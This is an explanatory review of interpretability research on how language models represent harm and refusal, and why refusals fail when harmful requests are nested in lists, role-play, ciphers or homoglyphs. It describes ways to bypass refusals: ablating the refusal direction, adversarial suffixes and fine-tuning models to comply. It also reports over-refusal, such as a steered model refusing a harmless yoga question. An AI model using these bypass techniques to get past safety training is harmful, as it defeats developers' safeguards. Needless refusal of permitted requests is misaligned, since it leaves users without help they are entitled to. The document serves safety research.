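# Where language models decide to refuse when a harmful request is nested in other content

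## How a language model refuses, and what nesting a request means

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program then picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Chat-trained models still only continue a sequence of tokens, according to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library. Their developers have trained them further, so that the likely continuation is a helpful answer if the request is ordinary and a refusal if it is harmful.

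Refusals tend to open with stock phrases. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, who traced refusal in 13 open chat models to one direction in their internal activity, noticed that Llama and Gemma models tend to begin with "I cannot", and Qwen models with "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This gave them a way to estimate refusal before the model has written anything. They add up the probabilities of the tokens that open such phrases, call the sum $P_{\text{refusal}}$, and take its log-odds:

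$$\log \frac{P_{\text{refusal}}}{1 - P_{\text{refusal}}}$$

A value above zero means a refusal is more likely than not. The shortcut takes little compute and works well for plain requests, but it covers only the first token, so it misses answers that start to comply and then stop, and answers that start as refusals and then comply.

Many models that refuse a harmful request when asked directly will answer it when it is nested in other content, such as a list of questions or a piece of fiction. We need a rough understanding of the network's structure to ask where the refusal fails.

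### Layers, heads and the two positions that matter

Inside the network each token is a vector, usually thousands of numbers long, which changes as it passes through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is an activation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write a layer as two additions:

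$$h' = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h' + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h')$$

Here $h_\ell$ stands for the activations after layer $\ell$. Every layer reads from and adds to a running vector for each token, which researchers call the residual stream.

$\mathrm{Attn}$ is a set of attention heads working in parallel. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give to each token up to that point, and carries information forward from the ones with the most weight. $\mathrm{MLP}$, short for multilayer perceptron, transforms each token's vector separately, so only attention heads can carry information computed at a harmful word to the place where the answer begins. Because heads use only the current and earlier tokens, the activation at the end of a request can depend on anything that came before it but nothing that comes after.

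A chat model also needs to be able to tell the user's words from its own. The chat template takes care of this by surrounding every message with special tokens. In the Llama 3 format, which PyTorch documents with a sample conversation, a header naming the speaker precedes each message and an end-of-turn marker follows it. Suppose a user opens a conversation by asking how to forge a signature. The model then reads the following, in this order:

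| What the model reads | Name of the position |
|---|---|
| A marker that opens the prompt | |
| A header naming the user as the speaker | |
| "How do I forge a signature?" | Request position, in particular the last token, "?" |
| A marker that closes the user's turn | Answer-start position |
| A header naming the assistant as the speaker | Answer-start position; its last token is the last one before the answer |

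Hugging Face explains that the final header signals that an assistant's message comes next. Some models have no such header, so their answer-start position consists only of the marker that closes the user's message.

Refusal seems to depend on those last template tokens. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the last token of the request with the last token of the template. They did so because the models refused far fewer harmful instructions when they deleted the template tokens after the request, as they explain in a LessWrong post of the same title. They infer that refusal forms at these tokens, at least in some cases. At both positions the model has already read the whole of a plain request, so any difference between them reflects what the model has computed, not how much of the request it has read.

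### Four ways to nest a request

A nested request is a harmful request placed inside other content, and the text around it is called the wrapper. An experimenter can hold the wrapper fixed and change only the request. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, for example, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) wrote a benign counterpart for each harmful request, with the same topic, grammatical form and type of output, and put both into the same wrapper. If the counterparts are well matched, differences inside the model should come mostly from the harm rather than from the wrapper or topic.

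In a list, the harmful question appears among harmless ones in its ordinary wording. In role-play, the wrapper adds a persona, a scenario and instructions for the response, but the request is still stated openly. Chowdhury and colleagues placed some of these instructions after the request. Because tokens cannot attend to later tokens, text after the request cannot change the activations at the request position and can affect the refusal only at later positions.

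Code and encoding change the request itself. It may be written as part of a program, in a cipher, or in look-alike characters from other alphabets (homoglyphs). Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, point out that researchers testing such requests usually put the coded text in a template that identifies it as encoded and includes an instruction to work with it. This changes both the form of the request and the prompt around it. To separate the two effects, they propose a control that puts ordinary, readable text in the same template.

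The remaining form is a harmless task, such as translation or summarisation, performed on harmful text. This case is less clear-cut than the others because refusal is not always the right response. A moderator, for example, may have good reason to want a threat translated.

### What a count of refusals can show

Most evaluations of nested requests report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. A model can also give a harmless answer without refusing, so Chowdhury and colleagues sort responses into refusal, harmful compliance and other. Arditi and colleagues likewise keep two scores, one from searching for stock refusal phrases and one from a separate model that classifies the answer as safe or unsafe. Such classifiers make mistakes. The one that Zhang and colleagues tried flagged between 61 and 70 percent of the responses to plain, harmless prompts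 as successful attacks, and they stopped using attack success rates.

The opposite error is over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request. Failing to measure it can reverse the conclusion drawn from a test. Zhang and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests and 100 benign ones on matching themes to several open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, first in plain text and then in homoglyphs. In plain text, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 92 percent of the harmful requests and 10 percent of the benign ones. In homoglyphs, it refused 99 percent of both, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 91 percent of the harmful requests and 30 percent of the benign ones. A test that sent only harmful requests in homoglyphs would rank Llama as the safer model, although its refusals no longer depended on whether a request was harmful.

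Zhang and colleagues call the difference between the two refusal rates the harm gap. It fell from 82 points to zero for Llama and from 81 to 61 for Qwen. The complete collapse is specific to this model and encoding, since Llama's gap was still 18 points with another substitute alphabet. But even without a complete collapse, a refusal rate means little unless it is compared with the rate for harmless requests in the same wrapper.

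### Three ways for a refusal to fail

Even a well-controlled count of harmful answers to nested requests does not show which of three possible failures inside the model caused each one.

A model that complies with a nested harmful request may never have registered the harm. Here, a model registers harm if its activations somewhere, most likely at the request position, differ between harmful and harmless requests in a way that later computation could use. If a cipher or an unfamiliar format leaves no such difference, the model has no basis for refusing.

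Alternatively, the model may have encoded the harm, but this did not lead it to refuse. Chowdhury and colleagues call the proposed link between encoding harm and refusing the "safety relay". That link could fail, since Zhao and colleagues found that models encode harm and refusal separately.

Alternatively, the model may have begun to refuse before something overrode the refusal. The activations at the answer-start position may have favoured refusing, while an instruction about the form of the answer favoured complying more strongly. The model may even have written the first words of a refusal before complying.

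From outside, the first two look identical, and so does the third unless the output contains some words of refusal. Barez and colleagues make the general point that two models with the same inputs and outputs may carry out radically different computations. A popular explanation of these failures, which Zhang and colleagues recall and which Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt named "mismatched generalisation" in 2023, doesn't settle the matter either. It holds that safety training carries over to new kinds of input less well than the model's abilities do, so a model may be able to read a request in a form that its safety training never covered. This could equally mean that the model doesn't detect the harm in the new form or that it detects the harm but was never trained to refuse in response to it in that setting.

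The distinction matters because each failure needs a different repair. If the model never registers the harm, a detector that reads its activations will find nothing, so developers have to broaden the training examples or translate the input into plain text before checking it. If the model registers the harm but this doesn't lead to refusal, a detector can read the signal directly, or further training can strengthen the link, as *HARC* (2026) attempts by coupling the directions for harm and refusal. Neither approach is the obvious one for an overridden refusal, where the weak point is the opening of the response. That repair has to protect a refusal once it has begun, or let the model return to one partway through an answer. The type of failure may also vary between wrappers and between models.

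### Four tools for telling them apart

Most work in this field starts from a direction, a line in activation space along which some property varies. Researchers usually find one by taking the difference in means. They average the activations for harmful prompts at one layer and position, do the same for harmless prompts, and subtract the second average from the first.

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

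A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as harm, from a model's activations. If the probe succeeds on new prompts, the activations contain information about that property, but the model may not use it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example. A network takes three numbers $i$, $j$ and $k$ and has three internal units, which hold $i+j$, $k$ and $i+j+k$. The output depends only on the third unit. A probe on the first unit recovers $i+j$ perfectly, yet deleting that unit would not change the output.

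A linear probe's failure to find information is no more conclusive than its success. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains that such a failure may only show that the information is not in a form a linear probe can extract. A probe trained on plain prompts may also fail on nested requests merely because the wrapper has shifted the activations.

To learn whether something matters, one has to intervene. Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs, with a strength $\alpha$ that the experimenter chooses:

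$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha r$$

If adding a direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, the direction can influence refusal. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding more than that, because adding the direction may affect several features at once or work through a path that the model doesn't normally use.

Ablation is removal. For a direction scaled to length one, $\hat r$, it subtracts whatever part of the activation lies along it:

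$$h \leftarrow h - (\hat r^{\top} h)\,\hat r$$

Researchers can also ablate a component, for example by setting the output of an attention head to zero or to its average. If refusals then disappear, they depended on that component. If refusals continue, the result is ambiguous, because the model may have relied on a second copy of the same information elsewhere.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines activation patching as overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which leads to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome". The experimenter runs both, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with one activation taken from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation was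 enough to cause the shift. To study refusal, one can save the activations at the answer-start position from a plain request that the model refused, insert them into the run on the nested version, and see whether the refusal comes back. Because patching transfers everything at the chosen location, a positive result locates the cause but doesn't identify which of the properties stored there was responsible.

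None of the four tools can distinguish the three failures by itself. If a probe can still separate harmful from harmless requests inside the wrapper, that is evidence against the idea that the model never registered the harm, but a failed probe is only weak evidence for it. To argue that the refusal signal was lost, researchers must also show that the signal at the answer-start position is weaker than for a plain request, and that restoring it by steering or patching makes the model refuse again. If the refusal was overridden, the signal at that position should be strong even though the model gives a harmful answer. All these tests require access to activations, which companies rarely provide for their commercial models, so the evidence comes mostly from models with published weights, ranging from about 1 to 72 billion parameters.

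## The refusal direction

Studies of nested requests usually track refusal with a direction that Arditi and colleagues extracted in 2024. They tested mostly plain requests on 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Those models are now old, but researchers still use the method. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), for example, applies it to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, although it averages over refused and answered prompts rather than harmful and harmless ones.

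### Averaging, then selecting by effect

For each model, Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They computed the difference between the two sets' mean activations at every layer and every token of the answer-start position, and treated each difference as a candidate direction.

Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the harmful instructions average $(3,1)$ and the harmless ones $(1,1)$. The difference is $(2,0)$, so the groups differ only in the first coordinate. Adding it to the harmless average gives $(3,1)$, the harmful average. Scaled to length one, the direction is $\hat r = (1,0)$, and ablating it from the state $(3,2)$ gives

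$$(3,2) - 3\,(1,0) = (0,2)$$

Removing the refusal direction sets the first coordinate to 0 and leaves the second unchanged, along with anything the model has encoded there. The harmless average on the first coordinate is 1, so removal erases that coordinate instead of resetting it to a typical harmless value.

Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five template tokens after the user's message, which makes 160 candidate directions. Arditi and colleagues tested each one on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions, and picked the one whose removal made the model least likely to refuse the harmful instructions. Adding the direction also had to make the model more likely than not, on average, to refuse the harmless instructions, and removing it had to leave the model's predictions on them almost unchanged. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might merely block the first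 word of "I cannot".

In nine of the 13 models, the selected refusal direction came from the last token before the answer. In both Llama 3 models, it came from the marker that closes the user's turn. Its depth ranged from about a quarter of the way through Llama-2 70B to more than three quarters of the way through Qwen 72B.

### Is it necessary, and is it sufficient?

To test whether refusal depends on the direction, Arditi and colleagues removed it at every layer and token while the models answered the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set. In Llama-3 8B, the share of answers with a refusal phrase fell from 95 to 1 percent, and the share that a separate classifier rated safe fell from 97 to 15 percent. With the direction removed, therefore, at least 14 percent of the answers contained no refusal phrase but were still rated safe.

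The models still worked after the refusal direction was removed, so a general breakdown does not explain why they stopped refusing. Their scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, with a few exceptions, though all 13 did worse on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Llama-3 8B could also still write a standard refusal sentence when asked, so the removal had not simply blocked the words.

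In a test on 100 harmless instructions, adding the direction at only the layer it came from was sufficient to make the models start refusing. When asked for the physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that such information could be dangerous.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, repeated both tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and got nearly the same result. Removing the direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 98 to 1 percent, and adding it raised refusals of harmless ones from 0 to 100 percent. They also tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had learned to imitate example answers but had not gone through the later stages of training. In that model, adding the direction again produced refusals every time, but removing it only lowered refusals of harmful requests from 99 to 79 percent, so most of these refusals did not depend on the direction.

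The original result is also weaker on necessity, the claim that a model needs the refusal direction in order to refuse. Llama-2 7B comes with a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation. After the refusal direction was removed, the model gave harmful answers to 23 percent of 159 requests with this prompt and 80 percent without it. The prompt's safety rules can't fully explain this gap, because the same text made little difference to two Qwen models. At least in Llama-2, the text around a request affects how much refusal depends on the direction, and nesting a request changes that text.

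*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that removing the refusal direction works less reliably in models that write out their reasoning before answering, and typically lowers their scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5 to 30 percent. Refusal in these models seems to be more entangled with other abilities.

### A suffix that suppresses the direction

Arditi and colleagues also studied one way refusal fails, the adversarial suffix. This is a string, usually meaningless to people, that an automated search has tuned so that a model answers a harmful request when the string is added to the end. They tested 128 harmful instructions on Qwen 1.8B alone, with one suffix tuned for that model, and with a random string of the same length.

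Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. At the last token before the answer, the activation's cosine similarity with the refusal direction was high for the plain harmful instructions and stayed high with the random string. With the adversarial suffix, it dropped to about the level of harmless instructions.

The suffix comes after the request, so it cannot have altered the activations there, and the loss must have happened at later tokens. The eight attention heads that normally contribute most to the refusal direction contributed much less, and their attention had moved from the instruction to the suffix. We would expect this if the harm was represented but the refusal failed to form. However, the experiment covers only one suffix in one small model, and it shows that attention and the refusal signal changed together, not that the change in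 attention weakened the signal.

### Does one direction cover every refusal?

The refusal direction transfers well across languages. *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* reports that one direction transfers among 14 languages. The exceptions are directions derived from languages in which the model has little safety training. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) finds that a direction from English prompts works in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, but directions from Bashkir and Tajik prompts have no reliable effect in any language, including their own. This suggests that a difference in means captures little where a model seldom refuses, more than it suggests that these languages have separate refusal mechanisms.

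A harder test is whether a single direction accounts for refusals made for different reasons. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen 7B. Some kinds concerned harm, such as hate speech or help with crimes. Others were unrelated to harm and covered requests that were incomplete, needed abilities the model lacks, or treated the model as a person.

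In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Sampling noise can't explain these differences, since directions from different prompts of the same kind had similarities above 0.95. The directions for safety-related kinds were more similar to each other than to the rest.

The researchers then steered the models along each direction, with similar effects. As they increased the strength, the models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, until they refused nearly everything. Joad and colleagues conclude that all 11 directions act as one shared control and differ mainly in how they make the model refuse. In Gemma, the direction from requests that treat the model as a person produced refusals about being an AI without a body, while the crime direction produced refusals about law and safety. The contrast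 was weaker in Llama, where nine of the 11 directions mostly produced safety-style refusals.

"One shared control" slightly overstates the paper's results. At full strength the directions necessarily look alike, because a model that refuses everything has the same refusal rates whichever direction caused it. At a middle strength in Gemma, the direction for requests that treat the model as a person and the direction for harmless requests that sound dangerous both gave a refusal rate of 95 percent on harmful requests. But the first made the model refuse 38 percent of harmless requests, and the second 65 percent. The trade-off has the same general shape for every direction, but some directions cause more refusals of harmless requests at the same refusal rate on harmful ones.

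In Gemma, removing a direction computed from a single kind of refusal never reversed more than 14 percent of the refusals in a mixed test set. Removing one computed from all 11 kinds together reversed 81 percent, compared with 87 percent in Qwen and 70 percent in Llama. Joad and colleagues take this as evidence that the different kinds of refusal share a common component. The mixture plausibly isolates that component better because an average over hate speech prompts alone also contains the topic of hate speech, and mixing the topics cancels much of that out.

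They looked for the common component with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each kind of refusal, they listed the 1,000 features whose activity best distinguished refused harmful prompts from answered harmless ones. At each of three layers in Gemma, close to 900 features were on all 11 lists. Some of that overlap may come from the method, because ten of the 11 kinds used the same pool of harmless prompts for comparison.

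*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also finds that the two kinds of refusal partly overlap. A boundary learned from safety refusals recognised refusals for lack of knowledge with 80 to 86 percent accuracy, but a boundary learned from the latter recognised safety refusals with only 58 to 63 percent accuracy. Refusals also form separate clusters for tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis, according to *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026).

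### Is it the only direction that works?

Even for plain harmful requests, the difference in means might be one of many directions with the same effect. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for others without averaging anything. They started from a random direction and adjusted it step by step until removing it made the model answer harmful requests, adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it left harmless answers as they were. They then searched for whole regions of such directions, in the form of a cone:

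$$\mathcal{R}_N = \left\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;\middle|\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \right\} \setminus \{0\}$$

The vectors $b_1,\dots,b_N$ are perpendicular, and any sum of them with non-negative weights is in the cone. For example, if $b_1=(1,0)$ and $b_2=(0,1)$, the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane.

They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. The models came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families and had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The evidence is weaker for the larger cones, because as they added dimensions, more of the directions they sampled from the cone worked poorly, especially in the smaller Qwen models.

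Perpendicular directions are not necessarily separate mechanisms. Removing $v$ at one layer leaves the component along a perpendicular $r$ unchanged at that layer, but later layers compute from the altered activations. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing either of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers. They therefore required that removing one direction not change how strongly the activations express the other at any layer. Several refusal directions met this stricter condition. Each had less effect alone than the difference-in-means direction, but in Gemma 2 2B removing four or more together had a greater effect.

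This is good evidence that the difference-in-means direction is not unique. It is weaker evidence that refusal involves several distinct mechanisms, because the search tuned every direction towards the same target answers and refusals. The researchers acknowledge this limitation. The model produced those targets while steered with the difference-in-means direction. The new directions could all feed into the same later computation.

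Piras, Mura and colleagues (2026), in *SOM Directions Are Better than One*, returned to using averages, but used several instead of one. They trained a self-organising map, a grid of points that move towards the data until each settles in a different region. A map with only one point settles at the overall mean, so the difference in means is a special case of this method. They fitted 16 points to the activations of 4,000 harmful prompts and subtracted the harmless mean from each point.

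In the two-dimensional example, suppose the harmful prompts form equal clusters around $(3,0)$, $(3,1)$ and $(3,2)$. Subtracting the harmless mean $(1,1)$ gives $(2,-1)$, $(2,0)$ and $(2,1)$. Their average is the original direction, $(2,0)$, but removing only that direction leaves the second coordinate, in which the clusters differ. In all eight models that Piras and colleagues tested, removing several directions suppressed refusal more than removing one. Removing the single direction also worked less well in their tests than in the original study. When they removed it from Llama-2 7B with the default system prompt, the model gave no harmful answers.

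Their directions were moderately to strongly aligned with one another, and they object that a search for perpendicular directions may discard useful ones. This conflicts with Wollschläger and colleagues less than it seems to, because a cone with perpendicular edges also contains many closely aligned directions. For example, $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ both lie in the quarter-plane above and have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Both methods also affect the geometry they find. Wollschläger and colleagues' search requires perpendicular edges, while the other method subtracts the same harmless mean from every point, which by itself makes the results point in similar directions.

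None of this contradicts Arditi and colleagues' finding that a direction with these effects exists. They described their work as an existence proof and said their method of extracting the direction was probably not optimal. But the evidence contradicts the stronger reading, that the model's decision comes down to one number. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) likewise calls the decision multidimensional in models given a prewritten opening to their answer.

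### Harm, refusal, or both

The "refusal direction" is named for its effect. It is computed from prompts that differ in harmfulness, but models also refuse most harmful requests and few harmless ones, so the average difference mixes harmfulness with refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger", or have no simple meaning. Gemma's excuse about yoga is consistent with the model having come to treat the topic as dangerous, but it could also be a stock phrase that goes with refusing.

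Base models, which have not yet had chat training, seldom refuse, so they can be used to test whether the refusal direction appears without refusal. In four base models, Arditi and colleagues found that harmful prompts already produced activations close to the corresponding chat model's refusal direction, while harmless prompts did not. A model can therefore express the direction strongly without refusing. Arditi and colleagues infer that safety training uses an existing representation.

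Du and colleagues report a result that seems to conflict with this one, but both can be true. They computed a new direction within the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, and it barely resembled the one from the chat version. Removing the base model's direction from the chat model left refusals at 95 percent. Both results could hold if, for example, harmful and harmless prompts differed by $(1,5)$ in the base model and the chat model's direction were $(1,0)$. The prompts would then differ along the chat model's direction, even though the cosine similarity between the two vectors would be only about 0.2.

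A more direct approach is to vary refusal while holding harmfulness fixed. Joad and colleagues did this in Gemma 2 9B by comparing harmless prompts that the model refused with harmless prompts that it answered. The resulting direction was almost perpendicular to the usual one, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. If the usual direction stood for refusal in general, the two should have been close. When they compared refused with answered harmful prompts instead, the similarity was about 0.5, so the usual direction doesn't seem to stand for harm alone either. (The harmful prompts that a model refuses may simply be the more blatant ones, which would also raise this figure.)

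The direction also doesn't show where the model decides to refuse. Arditi and colleagues took candidate directions only from the template tokens after the request, so their search could not have picked an earlier position. They then removed the selected direction from every layer and token at once, so the sharp drop in refusals doesn't show which layers or tokens mattered.

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) shows that in Gemma 2 9B, removing the component of the refusal direction tied to harmful requests had almost no effect at layer 9 but a clear one at layer 20. At layer 31 it also changed the wording, from "I cannot provide instructions" to warnings that the request was dangerous. The layer where a direction is easiest to read may therefore come after the layers that determine whether the model refuses. If the reading there is weak for a nested request, the model may have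 failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected it at an earlier token without passing that information on.

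## The representation of harm, and how it differs from refusal

To tell whether a model failed to detect the harm in a nested request or detected it but did not refuse, researchers need a measure of harm that does not depend on refusal. Zhao and colleagues looked for one in chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using requests that were not nested in other content.

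### Two positions, two groupings

On ordinary prompts, harmfulness and refusal occur together. To separate them, Zhao and colleagues collected harmful requests that a model answered and harmless requests that it refused. At each layer and position, they measured whether the activations for these exceptions were closer to those for refused harmful requests or to those for answered harmless ones.

| Exception | Closer group at the request position | Closer group at the answer-start position |
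|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Refused harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | Answered harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

Activations at the last token of the request tended to group by its harmfulness, regardless of how the model responded, while those at the last token before the answer grouped by whether the model refused.

Zhao and colleagues also checked the other template tokens and the tokens just before the end of the request. The first pattern, in which both kinds of exception group by harmfulness, held in all three models only at the last token of the request. In a nested prompt, the request may sit in the middle of other text, so a reading taken a token or two away from its last token could miss the signal.

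Zhao and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for the second pattern. The answer-start position might also encode harmfulness, but wrongly. A model might answer a harmful request because the activations there represent it as harmless, and refuse a harmless one for the opposite reason. Grouping alone can't rule this out, so they used steering.

### The reply-inversion test

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction as the difference in means at the request position. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only around 0.1, according to their slides. Yet adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests. This would happen if the two directions represented the same thing, but also if the models represented harm separately and usually refused as a result.

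To separate these possibilities, Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which harm calls for a "yes" and not a refusal. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Their worked examples came out as follows:

| Request | Reply without steering | Reply after steering with the harmfulness direction | Reply after adding the refusal direction |
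|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The harmless case is weak evidence about the refusal direction, because the reply was already "No". In the harmful case, adding the direction changed the reply from "Certainly" to "No", whereas a direction that represented harm should have reinforced "Certainly". The refusal direction therefore seems to promote negative replies whatever the question. The harmfulness direction can't simply promote positive replies, since adding it makes models refuse plain requests.

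A reader of the researchers' LessWrong post objected that "No" is an answer here, not a refusal. The reader argued that the refusal direction might not control refusal at all if it leads a model to answer the question instead of declining it. One of the researchers replied that the name describes the direction's effect, which is to make the model produce words that decline or negate, depending on the context. The researcher said this may be shallower than a true refusal, and expected that without the instruction to choose between two words, some steered models would decline and others would still reply with something like "No".

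The objection is a good one, but it concerns the refusal direction. It does not undermine the evidence that the harmfulness direction is different, because the harmfulness direction moved the reply the opposite way.

### Harm or punctuation?

The request position has its own problem, because its activation also reflects which token is there. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) computed a harmfulness direction at that position in 1-billion-parameter models from 75 separate pretraining runs. The identity of the last token explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in how strongly prompts expressed the direction in 71 of the runs, and 3 to 5 percent in the other four.

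The likely cause is a difference in how the prompts ended. Of the harmful instructions that Chang and colleagues used to find the direction, 84 percent ended in a word rather than a punctuation mark, compared with 19 percent of the harmless ones. In most of these models, then, a direction meant to measure harm mainly measured how the sentence ended. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports the same problem in two widely used prompt sets. Every harmful prompt ended in a full stop and almost no harmless one did, so the final punctuation alone was enough to separate them almost perfectly. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before measuring anything else.

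Punctuation could also explain Zhao and colleagues' grouping result if their groups of prompts ended differently. Their reply-inversion result is harder to explain this way, because there is no obvious reason why a direction for punctuation would change an answer about harm. Punctuation did not account for everything in the smaller models either. When Chang and colleagues compared only prompts with the same last token, the remaining differences along the harmfulness direction correlated at 0.74 between most models pretrained separately on the same data, about as well as those along the refusal direction.

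In experiments on nested requests, the harmful request and its harmless counterpart should therefore end in the same token, since a shared wrapper alone is not enough of a control.

### When refusal goes, harm stays

If models represent harm separately from refusal, it should be possible to remove refusal and leave the representation of harm in place. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to comply with harmful instructions and found that this barely changed the harmfulness signal, which their proposed detector, Latent Guard, relies on. On their project page, they add that the refusal signal barely changed either. If so, the fine-tuned models complied despite that signal, and the training must have acted on something that comes after it.

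Llorente-Saguer tested a more direct way of removing refusal on 12 models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. Each family supplied a base model, a chat model and a chat model with weights edited to remove the refusal direction. For each prompt, Llorente-Saguer took the highest value of every coordinate over all the request's tokens, then looked for a direction along which harmful and harmless prompts differed.

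The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. The average over the 12 models was 0.982, and removing the refusal direction changed AUROC by at most 0.003.

Base models scored about as well as chat models, although they seldom refuse, so what probes read as harm can't merely be the model's preparation to refuse. The result doesn't show that the models use the signal. It also doesn't show that harm stays readable inside a wrapper, because the prompts were all plain English.

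### Can harm change without refusal?

In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim, that there is a double dissociation between harm and refusal. The term comes from the study of brain injuries, where it describes two patients who have each lost an ability the other kept. Here it would mean that a model's representation of harm and its refusal can each change without the other.

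They extracted a harm direction and a refusal direction from each of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. First they disabled the attention heads most responsible for refusal. In this altered model, they trained a linear probe to separate harmful from harmless prompts, and used its direction as the harm direction. For the refusal direction, they computed how much disabling the heads changed each prompt's activation, and trained a second probe to separate the changes for harmful prompts from those for harmless ones. Any side effect of disabling the heads that is the same for all prompts then cancels out.

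With averages in place of probes, the two axes are roughly

$$v_H \approx m_{\text{harmful}} - m_{\text{harmless}}$$

$$v_R \approx (n_{\text{harmful}} - m_{\text{harmful}}) - (n_{\text{harmless}} - m_{\text{harmless}})$$

where $n$ is the average activation in the normal model and $m$ the average with the heads disabled.

To test the harm axis, Wu and colleagues wrote 100 prompts with both an innocent and a sinister reading, half of them story openings and half requests for instructions. One request was for an effective way to silence someone, which Llama normally took as a question about a noisy person. They then added the harm axis and recorded how often each model took the sinister reading and what it did next.

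| Model | Sinister readings per 100 prompts | Refused | Harmful content with a warning | Harmful content without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42 | 4 | 38 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 74 | 69 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96 | 90 | 6 | 0 |

Without steering, Mistral took the sinister reading of 27 prompts and Qwen of 8, and neither refused any of them. The harm axis therefore changes how these models interpret a prompt. But in Mistral and Qwen, more than 93 percent of the sinister readings under steering ended in refusal, so the two usually occurred together rather than dissociating.

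Only Llama fits the claim, and not very well. A warning is also a safety response, and half the prompts called for a story, which a model can make dark without breaking any rule. Wu and colleagues say that the prompts were not technically violations, which is why Llama did not refuse them. In their examples, steering made Llama's stories dark but made it refuse requests for instructions.

A one-way link explains the evidence better. A model's representation of harm normally leads it to refuse, but refusal can disappear while that representation remains intact. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that adding the harmfulness direction makes models refuse. It also agrees with Maruyama and Pace's results from tracing harm directions through the training of OLMo 3 7B, an open model with published intermediate versions. The finished chat model refused about 31 percent of a mixed set of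 harmful and harmless questions. Adding a harm direction made it refuse far more often, sometimes on nearly every question, while subtracting the direction reduced refusals only modestly. Maruyama and Pace infer that the representation of harm is only one input to refusal.

### Why results on depth disagree

The similarity between the representations of harm and refusal changes with depth. Wu and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between their harm and refusal axes was about −0.9 in early layers and moved close to the level of random vectors in late ones, which is near zero for vectors with thousands of coordinates. *HARC* reports a different curve for Llama-3.1-8B, in which the similarity peaks around layer 12 of 32 and falls in layers 20 to 28.

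Both studies find that the harm and refusal directions are far apart in late layers, but they disagree about earlier layers. The models can't explain the disagreement, because both studies used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. It may arise because the two studies measured different directions.

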